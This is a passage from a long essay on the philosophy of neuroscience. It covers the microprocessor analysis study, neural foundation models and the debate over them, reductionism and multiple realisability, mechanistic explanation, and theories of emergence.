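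None of these methods recovered the chip's design, partly because they measured which parts were necessary and which activity was correlated, and did not test for a hierarchy. In the chip, transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders and adders carry out instructions. The games also used many functions at once. Jonas and Kording think the damage experiments would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat the same sum. They could also have looked for an adder if they had had a theory that predicted one.

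The study is very good evidence for premise 5. Its simulation was exact and anyone could inspect all of it, yet the usual analyses did not explain how the chip worked. The chip itself can be understood, since electrical engineering students learn how processors work every year.

### Is the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording concede that a neuron has far more inputs than a transistor and responds partly at random, and that many slow neurons work in parallel in a brain. But they argue that most of the differences between a chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one kind of part, no randomness and nothing hidden from the experimenter.

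That answer works well if the trouble with brains is a shortage of data, but less well for methods that depend on how brains are built. Almost half of the chip's transistors were individually indispensable, while a mammal can usually lose a single neuron with no noticeable effect, so an experiment that destroys one part tests something different in each. Tuning curves also have a better record in brains than in the chip. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles. According to The Transmitter's essay on compression, this led to a general account of how the senses detect features in stages, which later inspired the artificial networks used in computer vision. The chip shows only that a tuning curve on its own does not establish what a cell is for.

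Another objection is that the chip did nothing a biologist would call behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues reserve that word for activity that helps an animal survive, whereas the chip ran ten seconds of a game with no player. Evolution and learning shaped an animal's neurons in a world where their responses mattered, so a neuron's preference for edges probably has something to do with seeing. A transistor has no comparable link to the brightness of a pixel. This explains why the tuning curves were misleading, but it doesn't show that the other methods work. Krakauer's team expected even a full recording of someone playing, analysed with better algorithms, to give no meaningful insight without a hypothesis about what the chip has to do for the game.

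Better methods may also exist. Jonas and Kording described their tools as classic and their use of them as naïve, so their result does not cover every possible analysis. But neuroscientists have not entirely replaced those tools. Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, judged in August 2026 that the field's analysis tools were mostly similar to those of 2014 (*The Future of the Brain, past and present*). Jonas and Kording recommend testing new methods on the processor, since a method that cannot find an adder in a chip known to contain one is probably not ready to be used on a cortex.

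### Behaviour first, or circuits first?

Krakauer's team argues that researchers should analyse a behaviour carefully before looking for the neurons behind it. A brain in a dish can produce many patterns of activity that never occur in an animal's ordinary life, so recordings alone do not show which patterns matter. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and a single circuit can produce more than one behaviour. Experiments that switch neurons on and off establish causes. But according to Krakauer's team, saying that a circuit "is involved in" or "underlies" a behaviour only restates the experimental result, without explaining how the behaviour comes about.

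Their best example is how animals locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a procedure that could turn this difference into a direction. A row of neurons receives signals from both ears through fibres that delay them by different amounts, and each neuron fires only when the two signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds earlier, the neuron whose left fibre takes 100 microseconds longer than its right one will fire. A neuron with a difference of 50 microseconds will respond to a sound from nearer straight ahead. The position of the active neuron therefore gives the direction of the sound.

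Biologists later found delay lines and coincidence detectors of this kind in barn owls. Krakauer's team finds it hard to imagine that recording and staining the owl's neurons would have produced such a rich explanation if nobody had first worked out the problem and a possible procedure for solving it. Gerbils, however, solve the same problem with a different procedure and a different circuit. This supports the team's case, because it shows that different circuits can perform the same task. It also counts against studying only behaviour, since researchers had to study the animals' neurons to find out that owls and gerbils locate sounds differently. Krakauer's team accepts this, and wants findings about neurons to feed back into theories of the procedure.

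People with Parkinson's disease move slowly because cells that release dopamine have died, but that does not explain why a lack of dopamine makes people slow instead of, say, clumsy. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that the disease reduces an unconscious motivation to move fast, by changing how the brain weighs effort against accuracy. Researchers then ran similar experiments on mice and found cells in the striatum, deep in the brain, whose activity rose and fell with the vigour of the movement. Suppressing those cells made the movements less vigorous. The researchers could recognise this effect as a change in vigour because of the earlier work on patients.

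The case for starting from the brain is that our descriptions of behaviour may be the wrong ones. Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, argues that many terms in neuroscience come from everyday psychology and are used both as the thing to explain and as the explanation. People say that we have memory because we remember, and that we remember because we have memory. Researchers then look for where "memory" happens in the brain, assuming that some part of the brain corresponds exactly to the word. Buzsáki warns that introspection may be a poor guide to how the brain divides up its work. A reply, *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, rejects the priority he gives to biology.

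The successful prediction about the fly's Dm3 neurons supports Buzsáki to some extent, because researchers made it from the connectome without first analysing a behaviour that depended on those cells. But they already knew that the cells belong to the visual system and roughly what a visual system has to do. Analysing behaviour first probably works best when the task is as clear as finding the source of a sound. For something like "attention", which nobody is sure is a single thing, it may be safer to start with circuits.

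### Predictions without mechanisms

Complete knowledge of the chip's mechanisms yielded no understanding of it. Some of the most accurate recent models of brains, by contrast, are built from recordings without specifying any mechanisms. Their makers call them foundation models, which are large artificial networks that learn from huge, varied datasets, usually by predicting hidden parts of the data, and that people can then adapt to new tasks.

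Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes an AI model that Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained on the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching action films. It predicts how the neurons will respond to new kinds of images, and it also works for new mice. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), by d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues at Meta, presents a similar model for people, TRIBE v2. It was trained on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans of 720 people and predicts a person's scan from video, sound and text. It predicts responses to new material and in new people, several times more accurately than the older linear models.

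Scans of this kind measure changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing many thousands of neurons. TRIBE v2 therefore predicts activity at the macro level without representing individual neurons. This makes it weak evidence for either side of the main argument, because it shows that people can predict a brain's activity without knowing how neurons work, but not whether knowing how neurons work would have been enough.

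These models succeed because different animals' brains have much in common. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* attributes their success to patterns of activity spread across whole populations of neurons. When monkeys compare two stimuli shown one after the other, for example, all the neurons in the prefrontal cortex take part in two sets of patterns, one for which stimulus appeared and one for when it appeared. Such patterns are similar in different animals doing the same thing, so a model can learn them from some animals and apply them to others, as Brennan and Proekt's two loops carried over from one group of worms to another.

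A model can also predict a system well for reasons that have little to do with how the system works. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of planetary orbits simulated with Newton's laws, and it forecast the planets' positions very accurately. But when they adapted it to calculate the force of gravity, the forces made no sense, and the law they implied changed with the data the researchers examined. The network had not recovered Newton's law of gravity.

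Centaur, a model of human decisions trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, predicts the choices of new participants better than older cognitive models do. But Serre and Pavlick (2025) report in *From Prediction to Understanding* that in some cases it predicts accurately even without any information about the task. If people tend to repeat their last choice, for instance, a model can predict their next one without any information about the options. People do not make decisions that way, so the model's accuracy does not show that it has captured how they decide.

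### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models like these will help anyone understand the brain. They also disagreed about whether understanding a brain requires a model of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). By then, several teams had invested tens of millions of dollars in such models. Stanford, for example, plans to collect data for five years to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or would be useful.

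Dan Yamins of Stanford thinks foundation models of the human brain could revolutionise neuroscience. One reason for hope is that training a model on many animals may force it to learn what their brains have in common, as *BrainWideBench*, a project for comparing such models, suggests. The mouse model gives this some support. Its makers trained it only to predict activity, but what it learned about each neuron also carried information about the cell's type, shape and connections.

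Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University are more doubtful. They accept the mouse result but think it falls well short of showing how the cortex computes, and they warn that neuroscientists may replace one black box with another of similar complexity. They propose studying how the models work internally, which is possible because researchers know every connection in an artificial network and can change any of them. In language models, researchers have found that adding one fixed pattern to the network's activity turns the word "good" into its opposite, "bad", and adding another turns it into the Spanish "bueno". Serre and Pavlick suggest looking for the same kind of regularity in human brain activity. Neuroscientists could then learn something about the brain from an idea found in a model, even if the two work differently. Jonas and Kording were more pessimistic when they compared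 brains with artificial networks in 2017, noting that even the people who built the more complex networks still did not understand how they worked.

Mariya Toneva takes a position between the two. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), she points out that nobody built AI models to explain the brain, and suggests using them as biologists use flies or mice, by disturbing and altering them in experiments. This seems sensible, though a model organism is informative only to the extent that it resembles the animal people care about.

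In The Transmitter's essay on why the models work, the author accepts that enough data might in principle let a model learn how a brain's signals turn into movement and sensation. But he or she suspects that this will be intractable in practice, because the relationship also depends on attention, the state of the body and perhaps the animal's whole history. The essay also describes a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers draw a map as large as their empire, and the map turns out to be useless.

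The dispute might matter less if the models led to treatments. An accurate forecast of seizures would be useful even if nobody understood it, and the public, which pays for most neuroscience, might be content with that. But preventing a seizure requires predicting the effect of an intervention, which is a harder test than predicting an undisturbed brain. Standard recurrent networks did poorly on this test in the optogenetic experiments. Another test is to look for cases where rival models disagree, an approach Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). Two models that forecast the same responses to ordinary photographs may forecast different ones to an odd image, and a recording can then show that at least one is wrong.

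## Can cognition be reduced to facts about neurons?

Both sides in the dispute over brain models assume that seeing, remembering and deciding are things brains do. Reductionists hold various stronger views, and the limits on predicting behaviour from neurons are a much bigger problem for some of them than for others.

### What reductionists claim

Some reductionists make a claim about what exists, that a mental state is just a state of the brain, as water is just H2O. Philosophers call this the identity theory, and J. J. C. Smart defended it in 1959. Others make a claim about method, that the best way to find out how the mind works is to study smaller and smaller parts of the brain. The most ambitious claim is about theories. On this view, the laws of psychology follow from the laws of neuroscience, so a complete neuroscience could explain everything psychology explains.

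People can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Gold and Stoljar (1999) point out in *A neuron doctrine in the philosophy of neuroscience* that an earthquake consists of the movements of an enormous number of particles, but nobody would explain one by following the particles. Marr accepted that seeing happens in the brain, but he advised researchers to begin with the problem that vision solves. None of the three claims is directly about prediction. The first is true of the lottery draw, for example, even though nobody can predict it.

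### Deriving a law about memory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel made the claim about theories precise in 1961. On his account, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's, usually with the help of bridge laws, which connect the terms of the two theories. He regarded such a derivation as a kind of explanation.

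Millikan gives a simple example of reduction in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Bridge laws identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. The cooks' law follows from these bridge laws and the chemical law that sodium bicarbonate and hydrogen ions produce carbon dioxide.

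Psychologists have a law of about the same size. People remember something longer if they study it in several sessions with rests between them than if they do the same amount of study in one go. A Nagelian reduction of this law might look like this:

1. Neural law: bursts of activity with rests between them change the strength of a synapse for days, while the same bursts without rests cause a change that soon fades.
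2. Bridge law: a study session is a burst of activity at certain synapses.
3. Bridge law: a lasting memory is a lasting change in the strength of those synapses.
4. Conclusion: sessions with rests between them produce lasting memories, and the same sessions without rests do not.

The conclusion does follow, and experiments on sea slugs and flies support something like the neural law. The problem is with the bridge laws. "Certain synapses" has to mean different synapses for a phone number and a poem, and different ones again in another person. We could say "whichever synapses store what the person learned", but that defines the neural term using the psychological term it was supposed to be connected to. The second bridge law is also too simple, because people sometimes fail to recall a name that comes back to them an hour later, though their synapses presumably held it all along.

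A correlation is not enough for a bridge law. Two accurate clocks always agree, but neither reduces to the other. Nagel allowed bridge laws to state empirical facts, and many of his successors have argued that these laws must state identities or at least lawful connections.

Even a successful derivation would give only the general law. Predicting whether a particular student will remember a particular poem next week would require grade 3 knowledge of her brain. So premise 4, about chaos, does not rule out reduction in Nagel's sense.

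### From single cells to a simulated worm

Barlow argued in his 1972 neuron doctrine that a picture of how the brain works could be "built up from knowledge of the interactions of individual cells". He expected single neurons to explain perception better than large groups. But he accepted that scientists might need a higher-level language to describe some activities, such as exploring an object by touch, as long as they could construct its terms from the interactions of neurons.

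Isolated cells don't interact, so Barlow's doctrine needs at least grade 2 knowledge. It also implies a kind of prediction, since someone who knew which few cells were active at a given moment, a grade 3 fact, should be able to work out what the animal perceives. The thesis that isolated neurons are not enough therefore does not contradict Barlow's doctrine, although people often treat him as the thesis's main opponent. By 1995 he was more cautious and said that the approach was making steady progress but had far to go.

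The philosopher Patricia Churchland's reductionism is mostly about method. In her 1986 book *Neurophilosophy*, she argued that psychology and neuroscience should evolve together, each revising its theories when they conflict with well-supported findings in the other. The studies of Parkinson's disease described earlier followed this method, because researchers used experiments on patients' movements to decide what to look for in the brains of mice. The method can use knowledge of any grade and does not require predicting behaviour from neurons.

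Churchland expects psychology to be reduced to neuroscience eventually, with neuroscience explaining the abilities that psychologists describe. Some psychological concepts might survive, as temperature did when physicists explained it by the motion of molecules. Others might disappear, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Gold and Stoljar object that she has shown only that neuroscience matters to psychology, not that it is enough to explain psychological abilities.

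The philosopher John Bickle calls his position "ruthless" reductionism, and it goes below the level of the cell. His main example is memory consolidation, which turns a fragile new memory into a durable one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, which Bickle wrote, experiments on flies, sea slugs and mice have all implicated the same chain of reactions inside neurons, ending with CREB, a protein that switches on genes. Animals bred with a change to one protein in this chain still sense, move and form short-term memories normally, but they cannot turn those memories into long-term ones.

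Bickle argues that we should expect more cases like this. The essential parts of a cell's basic machinery evolve very slowly, because most changes to them are harmful, and any mental process that affects behaviour has to act through that machinery.

This molecular account relies on the chemistry of individual neurons, which belongs to grade 1, and the evidence for it includes a successful prediction that disabling the chain makes long-term memory fail. It is probably the best evidence any reductionist has from a single case. But the chain is the same whether a fly has learned to approach a smell or to avoid it. What the fly will do depends on which synapses changed and where they lead, so the molecular account explains why a memory lasts but not what the fly remembers.

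Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, propose a much larger project to simulate the whole nervous system of *C. elegans* from its molecules up. They point out that the existing wiring diagrams, gene records and recordings are hard to combine because they came from different worms, so they want to collect several kinds of data from each of many animals. One part of the project would map the molecules in each neuron and work out how they produce the cell's electrical behaviour. Another would stimulate neurons one at a time or in groups and record the effects on the rest.

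This programme needs grade 3 knowledge, and its proponents would test it by making predictions. For example, they would remove an ion channel from the simulation and compare the result with a living worm that lacks the same channel. If the simulation worked, it would show that people can predict at least one animal's behaviour in practice from micro-level facts. It would be weaker evidence that they can do so from facts about isolated cells and wiring, because some of the measurements would come from active neurons in an intact worm.

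Boyden and Körding compare their plan to simulating a microprocessor from its transistors. Körding had already worked with Jonas on such a simulation, which was exact but didn't reveal how the chip worked. Boyden and Körding expect a model of the whole worm to yield predictions that researchers can test in mammals, and they note that principles from earlier work on sea slugs and crabs also held in mammals.

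### The objection from multiple realisability

The best-known objection to reductionism has nothing to do with how many neurons there are. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many different animals seem to feel pain, including mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses, although their brains are very different. A state that makes a creature feel pain is said to realise pain. Putnam's argument has two premises:

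1. At least some kinds of mental state can have physically different realisers.
2. If a kind of mental state can have physically different realisers, it is not identical to any one of them.

Putnam's argument starts from the premise that different kinds of physical state can realize the same kind of mental state, such as pain. Its second premise is that a kind of mental state realized in this way is not identical to any one of those physical kinds. It follows that at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one kind of physical state. The identity theorists had claimed that every kind of mental state was identical to some kind of brain state, so Putnam needed only one exception. The second premise is hard to deny, because if pain were identical to each of two brain states, the two would have to be the same state. Early critics mostly questioned what followed from the argument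 or proposed kinds of reduction that it does not rule out. Attacks on the first premise became common only later.

Fodor (1974) turned this into an objection to Nagel's model. In a psychological law, situations of one kind bring about situations of another kind, and deriving the law from neuroscience requires a bridge law for each kind. But if memory depends on the hippocampus in people and on mushroom bodies in bees, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests, then the bridge law for memory has to be that an animal has a memory if it is in any of a long list of neural states. Fodor thought that the states on such a list would almost certainly not form a kind that appears in any law of neuroscience, so the derivation would fail.

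Fodor accepted that every mental event is a physical event, but he argued that a kind of mental event need not correspond to a single kind of physical event. The string 1 1 2 contains three numerals but only two kinds of numeral. Similarly, your belief that it is raining and mine are the same kind of belief, but they could be different kinds of physical brain state.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described a man in the United States who sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows that he wants help and that the emergency number is 911 can predict that he will dial another 1. Pylyshyn argued that a physiologist who described only the man's neurons and muscles would miss the generalisation behind this prediction.

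The objection seems right about the generalisation but not about the prediction. Someone with grade 3 knowledge of the man's brain could in principle calculate that his finger would press the 1 again. The calculation wouldn't show that the same explanation covers a woman who learned the number from television and dials with her other hand. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, distinguishes the claim that physics can explain every individual event from the claim that it can explain every higher-level law. He argues that a reductionist thesis follows from one of the objection's premises. If physical facts determine the higher-level ones, and every physical effect has a physical cause, then physics has a kind of completeness that psychology lacks.

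Multiple realisability is an objection to deriving psychology's laws from facts about neurons, but it does not support the claim that behaviour is unpredictable from those facts. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds that Fodor himself wavers between saying that the higher-level sciences are independent in what we can know and that they are independent in reality.

### Different reductions for different animals

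One reply accepts both of Putnam's premises but limits each identity to one kind of creature. The philosopher David Lewis compared these identities to lottery results. "The winning number is 3" and "the winning number is 61" contradict each other unless they refer to different weeks. Similarly, pain could be one state in people and another in octopuses.

Jaegwon Kim developed a theory of local reduction, in which each bridge law applies only to creatures with a certain kind of structure. For example, if a creature has that structure, then it is in pain if and only if it is in a certain physical state. The reduction of temperature in physics is similarly limited. Temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, but not in a solid, a plasma or empty space, and most people still regard it as a textbook case of reduction.

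The reply works well if brains differ mainly between species. It is less attractive if they also differ between individuals, or in one person before and after a stroke, because the reductions then cover fewer and fewer cases. A law that applied to one person on one afternoon would hardly be a law. Kim accepted that his structural types would probably be narrower than species. He also drew a more radical conclusion, that if pain has realisers with different causal powers, then pain in general is not a proper scientific kind at all. (This differs from his argument that physical causes leave no work for mental ones.)

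### How neuroscientists sort brains

Other critics reject Putnam's first premise. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that philosophers have used an idea of a "brain state" that neuroscientists don't. Neuroscientists talk about activity in a particular part of the brain, so they need to decide what counts as the same part in different brains.

Neuroscientists usually classify parts of the brain by comparing species and by asking what each part does. Korbinian Brodmann's map of 1909, which anatomists still use, divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He based it on the types and layers of cells, but he studied 55 species and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded. His ultimate aim was a theory of function. In the 1980s Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used the effects of brain damage in monkeys to distinguish a visual pathway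 that identifies objects from one that locates them, and researchers later applied the distinction to people. If the same mental functions depended on very different brain mechanisms in monkeys and humans, this kind of work should have failed.

Bechtel and Mundale think multiple realisability looked plausible because philosophers compared minds coarsely and brains finely. The philosophers said that an octopus and a person were both hungry, ignoring the differences in what each wants and how it looks for food, but counted every difference between their brains. The octopus and the person are not in the same mental state if we describe hunger in enough detail, and they may be in the same brain state if we describe brains as coarsely as the philosophers described hunger.

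The diagnosis is convincing about hunger, but it is not a complete answer. We have no common scale for checking whether descriptions of a mind and a brain are equally detailed, so someone could keep adjusting one until it matched the other. The evidence also comes almost entirely from mammals. We can learn little about octopuses from finding the same visual areas in monkeys and people, and nothing about the silicon minds that Putnam thought possible. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has also argued that comparing brains across species is compatible with multiple realisation, because researchers can study differences as well as similarities.

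### Different in the right way

Polger and Shapiro (2016) accept that multiple realisation happens but argue that it is much rarer than philosophers assumed. In earlier work, Shapiro compared two corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. The difference in metal doesn't affect how they pull corks, so they are not different realisations of a corkscrew. Polger and Shapiro count two systems as different realisations only if they do the same thing in different ways and the differences contribute to their doing it.

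They apply this test to a famous experiment on ferrets. Researchers redirected the nerve fibres from the eyes of very young ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see. This is a weaker example of one function with two realisers than it first appears. The rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, so the function wasn't quite the same, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy typical of visual cortex, so the realiser wasn't entirely different either.

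Critics think the test is too strict or too far from what scientists do. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta says it would probably exclude many cases in which a living system keeps working despite changes in its parts. Biologists regard this robustness as an important fact about organisms. Polger and Shapiro have also changed their own verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2012 they denied that the camera-like eyes of mammals and the compound eyes of insects were a case of multiple realisation, but by 2016 they accepted it.

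### Does degeneracy help the objection?

The simulated lobster circuits, which produced nearly the same rhythm with very different synapses, seem to be the kind of example Putnam's argument needed. They may also pass Polger and Shapiro's test, because the differences often compensate for one another, as a strong synapse made up for a less excitable cell in the earlier example of two healthy animals. Aizawa argues that such compensating differences are genuine multiple realisation. The philosopher Carrie Figdor makes a similar case from brain scans, in which the same task can activate different areas in different people, or in one person at different times.

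Degeneracy rules out identifying a rhythm with one exact set of synaptic strengths, but it doesn't prevent us from deriving the rhythm from neurons. In the example, the same rule holds for both animals, with a healthy response whenever strength multiplied by excitability equals 4. The neural theory therefore determines which combinations of strength and excitability produce a healthy response. The same is true of a gas, in which an enormous number of arrangements of molecules have the same average energy and therefore the same temperature.

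Fodor's objection would be stronger if no neural theory explained why the items on the list belong together. There may be no such theory for memory in people, bees and computers, but nobody has shown that there is none for a single nervous system. The lobster's stomach rhythm also isn't a mental state, and it is uncertain how much of the simulated variation exists in living lobsters.

### Is biology enough?

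Gold and Stoljar think that reductionists often defend a modest claim and then draw an ambitious conclusion from it. The modest claim, which they call the trivial neuron doctrine, is that the mind is a biological phenomenon and that some science of the brain will explain it, perhaps with the help of psychology. Almost every scientist accepts this. The ambitious conclusion, the radical neuron doctrine, is that neurobiology alone will explain the mind, without psychological concepts. If that were true, neurobiology would eventually replace linguists' descriptions of grammar.

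The argument that neuroscience will explain the mind depends on what "neuroscience" means. Its premises are that the mind is the activity of the brain and that neuroscience is the science of the brain. Neuroscience in this sense can include psychologists who study the brain by studying behaviour. If the word covers only anatomy, physiology and chemistry, the argument assumes what it was meant to prove. Gold and Stoljar also reject the claim that psychology must reduce to neurobiology because neurobiology is more basic. By that reasoning, the explanation would belong to physics, which is more basic still.

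They test the radical doctrine on what they regard as the best case for it, Eric Kandel's work on learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*. The slug has about 20,000 neurons and pulls in its gill when touched. A light touch on its siphon, a small spout, causes only a weak response. If a tail shock repeatedly follows the touch, the slug learns to respond strongly to the touch alone. Kandel's team traced this learning to the siphon's sensory neurons. The shock activates other neurons that make the sensory neurons release more neurotransmitter, and the effect is greater in sensory neurons that have just been active.

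This explains why learning occurs when two events come close together in time. But the psychologist Robert Rescorla had shown in 1968 that closeness isn't enough. Some of his rats received shocks only while a tone was playing. Others received shocks during the tone and also at other times. Only the first group learned to associate the tone with the shock, because for the second group the tone gave no information about when a shock would come. With Allan Wagner, Rescorla described this kind of learning in an equation, which in a simplified form is

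$$\Delta V = a\,(\lambda - V_{total})$$

Here ΔV is the change in how strongly the tone predicts a shock, a is the speed of learning, λ is the strongest prediction the shock can produce, and V_total is how strongly everything present already predicts it. An animal learns in proportion to its surprise, which is the difference between λ and V_total. Suppose a is 0.5 and λ is 1. If nothing else predicts the shock, the tone's strength goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. But if shocks also come without the tone, the cage comes to predict them too. When V_total has already reached 0.9, the tone gains only 0.05.

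Gold and Stoljar argue that Kandel's theory faces a dilemma. If it covers only events that occur close together in time, it misses most of what psychologists know about this kind of learning. If it is compatible with every psychological theory of learning, it can't be a reduction of any particular one. They conclude that Kandel's neurons implement a process that psychology describes, as a till's transistors implement addition, and that we need the psychology to understand what the neurons are doing.

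This is a good argument against treating one kind of synaptic change as a complete theory of learning, but it is less convincing as an argument about the limits of neurobiology. Neurons can subtract. For example, an inhibitory cell that responds to cues the animal has already learned could weaken the signal from the shock, and someone who knew the circuit could then derive Rescorla's result. The reply *The churchlands' neuron doctrine* (1999) makes a related point, that we can't neatly separate a partial reduction from an implementation. Gold and Stoljar agree that the future of learning theory is open, and they object that reductionists treat it as settled.

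### The mechanists' middle position

Since about 2000, philosophers such as Carl Craver and William Bechtel have argued that neuroscientists explain what a system does by describing its mechanism, meaning its parts, what each part does, and how the parts are organised in space and time. On this view, neuroscientists rarely derive one theory's laws from another's.

Craver's main example explains at several levels how a rodent learns its way around. At the top level, the animal finds its way through a maze. Part of the mechanism for this is the hippocampus, which forms something like a map of the place. Within the hippocampus, synapses between neurons grow stronger. At those synapses, NMDA receptors let calcium into the receiving cell if the cell is already active when neurotransmitter arrives, and the calcium starts the strengthening. Each level is the mechanism for the one above it, and an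 explanation that covered only the receptors would leave out how their effects add up to a map.

Craver also has a test for whether something is part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. Blocking NMDA receptors in the hippocampus makes rats worse at learning where things are, and putting a rat in a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus. By this test alone, the heart would also count as part of the mechanism, since stopping it stops learning and running through a maze makes it beat faster. Craver excludes background conditions like a beating heart because their effects are too unspecific.

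Mechanists use grade 1 facts about the parts and grade 2 facts about how they connect, along with facts about the body and the surroundings. They need to predict what happens when someone interferes with a part, but not what an animal will do next. They agree with reductionists about what exists but deny that one level could replace the others. They disagree among themselves about whether to call their view reduction. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, lists Bechtel's account as a kind of reduction, while Craver presents his as an alternative to it.

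Even with a complete wiring diagram of the microprocessor, its registers and adders are hard to find without some idea of what the chip is for. Organisation therefore has to mean more than wiring, and the mechanists have a good reason to keep psychology even if every fact about the brain's organisation is also a fact about neurons.

The mechanistic account fits some explanations less well. Amit's mean-field derivation explains why recall collapses when a Hopfield network holds too many patterns, and it does so by leaving out which unit connects to which and how strongly. Some mechanists say that such mathematical models describe what a system does without explaining it. But the derivation shows why the collapse would come at the same ratio of patterns to units in any large network built by the same rule, which a full list of the parts and connections would not show.

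## Weak, strong and causal emergence

Emergentists think much of what brains do must be explained at the macro level, as the mean-field derivation explains why an overloaded memory network fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, emergence combines two claims, that something depends on its parts and that it is in some way autonomous from them. "Autonomous" can mean only that the thing is hard to calculate from its parts, or it can mean that the parts and their laws don't determine it. Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, complained that people who argue about emergence sometimes seem to share nothing but the word. Whether the five premises support emergentism depends on which meaning of "autonomous" we use.

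### What a perfect reasoner could not deduce

The philosopher C. D. Broad gave what became the classic definition of emergence in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925). He considered a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts are arranged in that whole and how they behave alone and in other combinations. The running of a clock is not emergent, because someone who had never seen a clock could work out how one runs from its construction and the general behaviour of springs and rigid bodies. Broad thought the properties of silver chloride might be emergent. As far as anyone then knew, a chemist could study silver, chlorine and all their other compounds and still have no idea of silver chloride's properties without examining a sample.

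Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If silver chloride's properties are emergent, even the archangel would have to look at a sample to learn what they are, so the obstacle is not the difficulty of the calculation.

Broad also pointed out that predicting a whole always requires a rule for combining the behaviour of its parts. Suppose one tap alone adds 10 litres a minute to a tank and another adds 8. Together they add 18 litres a minute if each has its own supply, but they may add less if they share a pipe. In mechanics, physicists have checked one rule for combining forces on so many different systems that we hardly notice we are using it. Emergence in Broad's sense means that some complicated wholes have a combining rule of their own, which we could not discover by studying simpler wholes.

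The pair of mutually inhibiting units is not emergent in this sense. Its memory follows from the units, their connections and the rule that inputs add up, and that rule works the same way in other networks. The crab neurons that experimenters joined through a computer also behaved as theorists had predicted. Premise 1, that connected neurons do things that none does alone, can therefore be true even if nothing in the brain is emergent in Broad's sense. Premises 2 and 3 are that the exact wiring and the physiology also matter. None of the premises implies that neurons combine by a special rule that operates only in whole brains.

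Quantum mechanics has weakened Broad's chemical example. In 1927 the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to calculate how two hydrogen atoms bond, and chemists now calculate many properties of compounds that nobody has made. But Broad had warned that he could give no conclusive example, because people disagreed about whether his definition applied to anything in chemistry or biology. He was much surer about smells. He thought the archangel could deduce that ammonia dissolves in water, and even what it does to the nerves of the nose, but could not know how it smells, or that it smells at all.

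### One set of laws, many sciences

Many scientists who talk about emergence mean a different idea, which comes from the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted reductionism, the claim that our minds and bodies obey the same basic laws as everything else. He rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis, his name for the claim that reductionism would let anyone start from those laws and reconstruct the world.

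Anderson's argument starts with the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom on one side of a triangle of hydrogens. The laws of physics are the same for both sides, and the nitrogen passes back and forth through the triangle about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. Living things make sugar that twists in only one direction, although the laws are the same for left and right. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and Anderson argued that large systems usually have less symmetry than the laws that govern them.

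The mean-field network described earlier has the same feature. Its rule treats +1 and −1 alike, but when there is little noise, nearly all the units end up with the same value. We can derive from the rule that the network will settle on one side, but we need to know its starting state to predict which.

Anderson's most telling evidence is the history of superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some cold materials. Physicists knew every basic law needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did. He concluded that each level of complexity needs new concepts that are as hard to discover as those of the levels below, and so "Psychology is not applied biology". But physicists did eventually explain superconductivity from those laws, so it shows a limit in practice. His argument also concerns people who know the laws but not the complete facts. Someone who also knew where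 every atom in a sugar molecule was could see which way it twisted. The argument therefore fits premise 5, which separates forecasting from understanding, better than it fits any claim that complete facts about neurons do not determine behaviour.

### Properties that only a simulation can reveal

The philosopher Mark Bedau wanted a definition of emergence that scientists could use without supposing that anything mysterious happens. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) called a macro-level state weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules one step at a time until the moment in question. The external conditions are the starting state, whatever enters the system later and, if the rules involve chance, the outcome of each chance event.

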